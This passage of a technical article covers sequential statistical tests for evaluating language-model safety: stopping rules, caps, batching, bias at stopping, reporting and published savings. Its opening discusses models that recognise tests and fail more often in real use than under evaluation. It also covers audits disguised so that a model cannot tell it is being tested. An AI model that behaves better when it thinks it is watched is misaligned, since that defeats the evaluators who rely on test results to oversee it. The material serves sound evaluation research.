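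Hsu and Arnesen's results are empirical evidence against this concern, since merely stating that a test was under way did not make the models behave better. But that statement gives no new information to a model that has already recognised the test, so the experiment is better evidence about misunderstood tests than about deliberate deception.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing information about specific evaluations and oversight methods from training data. This might keep tests informative for longer, though Cam says the case still rests on intuition and conceptual argument. Removing the information wouldn't stop a model from recognising an artificial scenario by its content.

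### Why test results cannot reveal the gap

Suppose one model fails 1% of the time everywhere, and another fails 1% of the time in tests and 20% in use. Any set of test results is equally probable under both descriptions, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 however many prompts are run, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. No prior, threshold or stopping rule can change this ratio, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of test results is zero.

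The team needs either data from use or an assumption about how the failure rate in use relates to the rate in the test. If the team assumes that a model fails at most three times as often in use as in the test, a 5% limit in use becomes a limit of 1.67% in the test. A model must then give 179 safe responses in a row to pass, instead of 59. The factor of three has to come from outside the test, for example from earlier models whose failure rates in both settings are known.

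A large gap between the measured and actual failure rates soon shows up in data from use. If the actual rate is 20%, a test against 1% needs about seven responses on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. If the rate has risen from 1% to 2%, the test needs about 765. In both cases, users see failures before the test reaches that threshold.

### When the chosen model changes later

Even a correct choice applies only to the version that the team tested. Anchors can reveal a change during the run, but a provider may also alter the model after deployment. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, compare a current model with its original version using an e-process. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each response a score between 0 and 1,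 for toxicity for example. The evidence is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the scores of the original and the current version. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier results which scores distinguish the two versions. The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference in behaviour that the team will accept. If the real difference is no larger, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε. The average multiplier is therefore at most 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to α, however long the monitoring lasts.

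Richter and colleagues removed the safeguards from three open models through further training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer samples, often only hundreds, to detect versions that had changed more.

As with the forecast monitors, an alarm shows that something has changed, but not that the change is harmful. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, because the shift test's null hypothesis is that the model has not changed much. When a provider announces a new version, the team should rerun the original test, with "not safe enough" as the null. The shift test is more useful for catching unannounced changes. Richter and colleagues suggest that a regulator could send the prompts while posing as an ordinary customer, which would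 also make the audit harder for the model to recognise.

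## Planning, capping and reporting a run

The error limits of a sequential test hold only if the team follows the rule it wrote down. The steps come in this order:

1. Write down the hypotheses, α, β, the statistic, its thresholds and the unit of observation. If several responses share a prompt or a template, the unit is the whole cluster.
2. Replay the rule on old results to see how often it errs and how long it takes.
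3. Set a maximum number of prompts, and decide what happens if the run reaches it.
4. Shuffle the prompts, fix the versions of the candidate, the judge and the test software, and run in batches.
5. After each batch, update the statistic and record its value.
6. Stop when the statistic crosses a threshold or the run reaches the cap, and report which of these happened.

A small pilot run can help with the first three steps. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests every pair of models on a leaderboard. It allows pilot data to inform the design, but only if those data are excluded from the test itself.

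### Replaying the rule on old results

To check α, the team needs a model that should not pass. It can simulate one by resampling whole clusters of old graded responses until the failure rate is exactly 5%. It can then run the rule on 1,000 sequences built this way. If the rule's true error rate is 5%, usually between 36 and 64 of the sequences will pass. A much higher count suggests that the rule ignores some dependence in the data.

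The replay should include hard cases. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated its sampling rules 1,000 times in each of four situations with known success rates. In the borderline situation, the model succeeded almost always on 95 of 100 inputs and 93% of the time on the other five, just short of the required 95%.

The simplest check on a comparison is to enter the same model twice, because any declared winner is then an error. Gao and colleagues did this on real benchmarks and found false winners when the test treated the items as an i.i.d. stream.

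Replaying the rule on old results from several candidates also shows how often it picks the wrong one, provided that the old ranking is reliable. Gao and colleagues ran ten models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over all 20 in nine cases, always because of three closely matched models. If the rule disagrees with the old ranking about candidates this close, that is only weak evidence of a fault in the rule.

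### What a cap does to α and β

Suppose the team runs the jailbreak SPRT of 5% against 2% with Wald's thresholds, and does not pass a model that is still undecided at the cap. The cap can only remove passes, so it lowers the chance of passing an unsafe model and raises the chance of failing to pass a good one.

| Maximum number of prompts | 2% model passes | 2% model still undecided | 5% model passes |
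|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75% | 19% | 4.1% |
| 400 | 86% | 7% | 4.7% |
| 520 | 90% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| No cap | 92.5% | – | 5.1% |

A cap of 300 prompts raises β to 25%, even though the average run for a 2% model is 205 prompts. Keeping β at 10% requires a cap of about 520.

No rule can meet both error limits within 300 prompts, since even the best fixed-size test needs 311. If the team passes every undecided model with at most nine failures at prompt 300, where the running total is still positive, β falls back to about 10%, but a model with a 5% failure rate then passes 7.5% of the time.

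Other methods also allow for runs that end without a clear winner or verdict. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, makes no choice or falls back on a baseline named in advance if no candidate meets the safety floor. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds "inconclusive" as a third verdict for tests of AI agents. Such verdicts will be common for models close to the limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) used a GLR test with a cap on queries to check whether a classifier treats two groups alike. The test often reached no conclusion within a realistic budget when the difference between the groups was close to the permitted limit.

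### Running in batches

Evaluation software usually sends many prompts at once. The SPRT and e-processes still work if the team checks them only at the end of each batch, because checking less often cannot create extra false passes. The team then has to finish the batch in which the statistic crosses its threshold, which adds about half a batch on average.

Group sequential designs build the batches into the test, with a cap and a fixed number of looks. Pocock's correction for repeated testing is one such design, and it uses the same significance level every time. The design that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 demands very strong evidence early and relaxes towards the end. For five equally spaced looks and a two-sided error of 5%, the levels are:

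| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

With 90% power, Pocock's design needs up to 21% more samples than a fixed-size test, and O'Brien and Fleming's needs up to 3% more. If the true difference is as large as planned, the average is just over two-thirds of the fixed sample for Pocock's design and three-quarters for O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's design suits quick screening, where many candidates differ by a lot. O'Brien and Fleming's is usually better for a final safety decision, because an early batch contains few failures and one or two lucky responses can change the result.

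These levels assume approximately normal statistics, which rare failures often don't produce. A team can calculate exact boundaries instead. For the jailbreak test, one design uses three batches of 115 prompts. A model passes if it has no failures after the first batch, at most four in total after the second, or at most ten in total after the third. The team rejects it after any batch that brings the total above ten. The exact error rates are α = 4.4% and β = 8.7%. The average run is about 270 prompts for models with failure rates of either 2% or 5%, compared with 205 and 141 for the SPRT. But no run exceeds 345 prompts, so the batch design is the better choice when a release date or a budget is fixed.

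### The failure rate at stopping looks too low

A test that stops as soon as the results look good tends to stop during a lucky stretch. In jailbreak runs where a model with a true failure rate of 2% passes the SPRT, the observed rate averages 1.4%.

A model with a true failure rate of 5% that passes by luck also has an observed rate of 1.4% on average. Every passing sequence is about 18 times as probable from a 2% model as from a 5% model, so among runs that pass, the distribution of failure counts is almost the same for both. The observed rate at the moment of passing therefore can't help tell the two models apart.

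The cleanest way to estimate the failure rate is to send a fixed number of fresh prompts after the decision and use only those. With 400 prompts, the standard error for a model that fails on 2% of them is 0.7 percentage points. A team that can't run more prompts can correct for the stopping rule instead. Suppose a candidate passes at prompt 154 with two failures, an observed rate of 1.3%. The corrected estimate is 1.8%, the failure rate at which a model would have a 50% chance of passing by prompt 154. The 95% upper bound is 4.3%, the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Both figures are valid only if the team followed its planned stopping rule. A confidence sequence gives a wider range but is valid even if the team didn't follow the rule.

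Choosing the best of several candidates adds a second bias in the same direction. In the earlier example of ten candidates that all fail 5% of the time, the lowest observed failure rate after 100 prompts averages about 2%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares selection rules for a system that repeatedly replaces itself with its best-measured variant. One rule, select-then-confirm, picks the winner on half of the data and accepts it only if it also beats the current model on the other half. Testing the winner again on fresh prompts removes both biases.

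### What to record and report

The log should contain every prompt in the order sent, every response and grade, the versions in use, and the statistic at every look. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, concludes that reproducing sequential methods requires complete logs. It also advises reporting test items, model calls, judge calls, human reviews and elapsed time separately, since a method may reduce one and increase another.

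Gao and colleagues point out that a finished table of scores cannot show whether runs were independent. Two runs with different random seeds may still share a provider's cache, so the team should record in the log how it collected the responses.

The report should say why the run stopped, even if a server broke or the budget ran out. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that an SPRT's certificate is no longer valid if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. The warning is right if the team then declares a pass based on the observed rate. Stopping early does not inflate α if only a likelihood ratio above the threshold counts as a pass and every other ending counts as undecided.

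The report should also list every run the team started. If a team tests a 5% model three times on separate prompts and publishes only a passing run, the chance of a false pass rises from 5% to about 14%.

A complete statement for the candidate above might read: "The candidate passed at prompt 154 of a maximum of 520, with two failures. The SPRT, checked after every response, tested a null hypothesis of a failure rate of 5% or more against an alternative of 2% or less, with α = 5% and β = 10%. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 1.8%, with an upper bound of 4.3%. There were no earlier runs."

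### What published runs saved

Reported savings depend heavily on the comparison. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives about 58 sessions for an SPRT that tests a success rate of 85% against 95%, compared with 184 for a fixed sample. But the 184 sessions are for a different task, estimating the rate to within ten percentage points. A fixed-size test of the same two rates with 5% errors needs 93 sessions, so the saving is about 38% rather than 68%. In a study of 7,605 trials on five models, Bhardwaj reports that an SPRT cut the number of trials by 78% in three agent scenarios. Such savings matter because agent runs are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that one complex run costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

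*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Ofir Arviv and colleagues at IBM Research, has the most detailed record for ordinary models. They replayed the stored results of 206 models that answer questions about images. Their test began with 600 examples, added 100 at a time and used Pocock's boundaries.

| Goal | Share of the full benchmark used |
|---|---|
| Estimate a score to within 3 points | About 15% |
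| Estimate a score to within 2 points | About 30% |
| Estimate a score to within 1.5 points | About half |
| Rank five of the top 15, treating gaps within 2 points as ties | 60% |
| Decide whether a new model is at least 2 points better | 63% |
| Discard models scoring below 60, and estimate the rest to within 2 points | 30% |

Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models. The test usually saved at least 60% of the examples when two models differed by more than 2 points, but it typically used the whole benchmark when they differed by less than 1.2 points. It separated 76% of the pairs, whereas a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. Part of this advantage comes from extra data, since the sequential test could use up to about 14,400 examples on a difficult pair. The better argument for the test is that it uses more examples only when a pair is hard to separate.

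The error rates in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* may be higher than stated. The paper does not correct for multiple comparisons, and ranking five models takes ten comparisons, each of which adds a chance of a false claim. It also assumes that results are independent, an assumption that clustered questions would violate. Its scores measured quality, where a 2-point gap is small, but in safety tests the same gap may be the difference between a 1% and a 3% failure rate.

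Gao and colleagues correct for all pairs of models and all updates. With ten models on GSM8K, their method settled 41 of 45 pairs after two full runs of the benchmark, 67% fewer runs than the best competing method needed. Their conclusions apply only to the benchmark's questions, not to similar new ones.

Savings elsewhere are similar. For example, STEP used roughly 30% fewer robot trials, and PULSE used up to 46% fewer model calls. Across the literature, Ling and colleagues find that sequential stopping needs little of the benchmark in clear cases but may need almost all of it when models are close. They find no fraction of a benchmark that is always safe to skip. Evaluating in stages can also take longer, even when it uses fewer prompts.

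### Stopping when the estimate is precise

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a tool called optstop that uses a different stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the tool, which fits a Bayesian model to the results and computes a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability if the model and its prior are right. It stops when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 percentage points. If reaching that width would take too long, it can stop once the interval is barely shrinking.

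Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. All the planned trials ran, and the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials, and scores from the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The reduction was smaller for pass-or-fail grades, at 59% to 84%, than for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial. Pilditch notes that an evaluation with fewer items or attempts has fewer trials to cut.

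A rare success can reveal a dangerous capability, so the tool requires a narrower interval before stopping when the estimated score is below 1%. It does this by multiplying the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings had a score that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately. The safeguard doesn't apply to very high scores, so a safety team should score an unsafe response as 1 and a safe one as 0. With the opposite scoring, a model that is safe 99.5% of the time gets no extra scrutiny. The tool's statistical model for pass-or-fail results also can't represent a failure rate below about 0.25% on any item, which rules the tool out for strict limits on severe harms.

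A narrow interval does not limit the chance of choosing the wrong model. An interval from 2% to 6.5% may be narrow enough to stop the run, but it does not show whether the model meets a 5% limit. The interval can also miss the true value. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained it about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore presents the width as a target for precision, not a guarantee of accuracy.

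Stopping on precision makes sense for the many evaluations that have no hypothesis to test. An institute that describes a model's abilities across 200 tasks wants a usable estimate for every task, and readers may later apply limits that nobody had chosen before the evaluation. The case for Wald's approach is strongest when the result triggers an action such as deployment, because then the error that matters is taking the wrong action.

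A team could also use a Bayesian rule to decide, passing a model as soon as the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 5% reaches 95%. With equal prior weight on all rates from 0 to 100%, this is almost identical to repeating a significance test at the 5% level after every response. A model with a 5% failure rate has a 9.7% chance of passing by prompt 123, and a higher chance if testing continues. Supporters argue that the posterior probability is still valid whatever the reason for stopping, provided that the prior was fixed beforehand.

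Both sides are right, because they are talking about different long-run rates. If the true rates of many candidates are spread as the prior assumes, at most 5% of those that pass under the Bayesian rule are unsafe. This is close to what a buyer of models wants to know, but the 5% bound fails for a developer whose candidates mostly lie just above the limit. The bound α holds for every candidate, so a regulator that doesn't know which developers it will face should insist on α. A team can get both a decision and a precise estimate by running the decision test first and then sampling until the interval is narrow enough.

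### A run in which nothing crossed the boundary

*Deadline-Valid Replay* (Rui Gao, ICML workshop, 2026) gives an example of a run too small for its question. The paper compares four ways of getting answers from Qwen2.5 models under a time limit, such as taking the first answer or sampling several. The apparent winner varied with the task and the deadline, but when Gao replayed the stored answers through a mixture e-process, no comparison reached the threshold of 20. The largest value was 3.675, from only three discordant prompts out of 120.

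Replaying the design would have predicted this. Each discordant prompt can at most double the evidence against equal performance, so three can bring it to at most 8, and passing 20 takes at least five in a row. Correcting for all the comparisons in the study raises the threshold to 1,440, which takes at least 11. If one prompt in 40 is discordant, as in Gao's best case, even the uncorrected test needs about 200 prompts on average, even if every discordant prompt favours the same side. The result is therefore not evidence that the methods perform equally well.

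### No published run has chosen the safest model

No research paper published up to early December 2026 appears to report using an SPRT or GLR test to select the safest of several language models. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

The closest studies all differ from using a sequential likelihood-ratio test to choose the safer of two models. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the SPRT to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but they test one model at a time against a limit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use a GLR test for fairness in a single classifier, and they don't claim that their thresholds guarantee exact error limits. Richter and colleagues compare the toxicity of two versions of a language model, but they use a betting test designed to detect any change.

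*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* uses a GLR rule to select the language model people prefer from several candidates, in pairwise comparisons simulated from Arena win rates. Taking each model's price into account cut the cost of the search by 2% to 6%. Replacing the GLR threshold with one based on confidence intervals made a larger difference, cutting the cost by 4% to 48%. This again suggests that proven GLR thresholds are stricter than necessary.

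For a first safety study, researchers could replay stored grades from models that have answered the same harmful prompts, and compare each early choice with the result on the full set.
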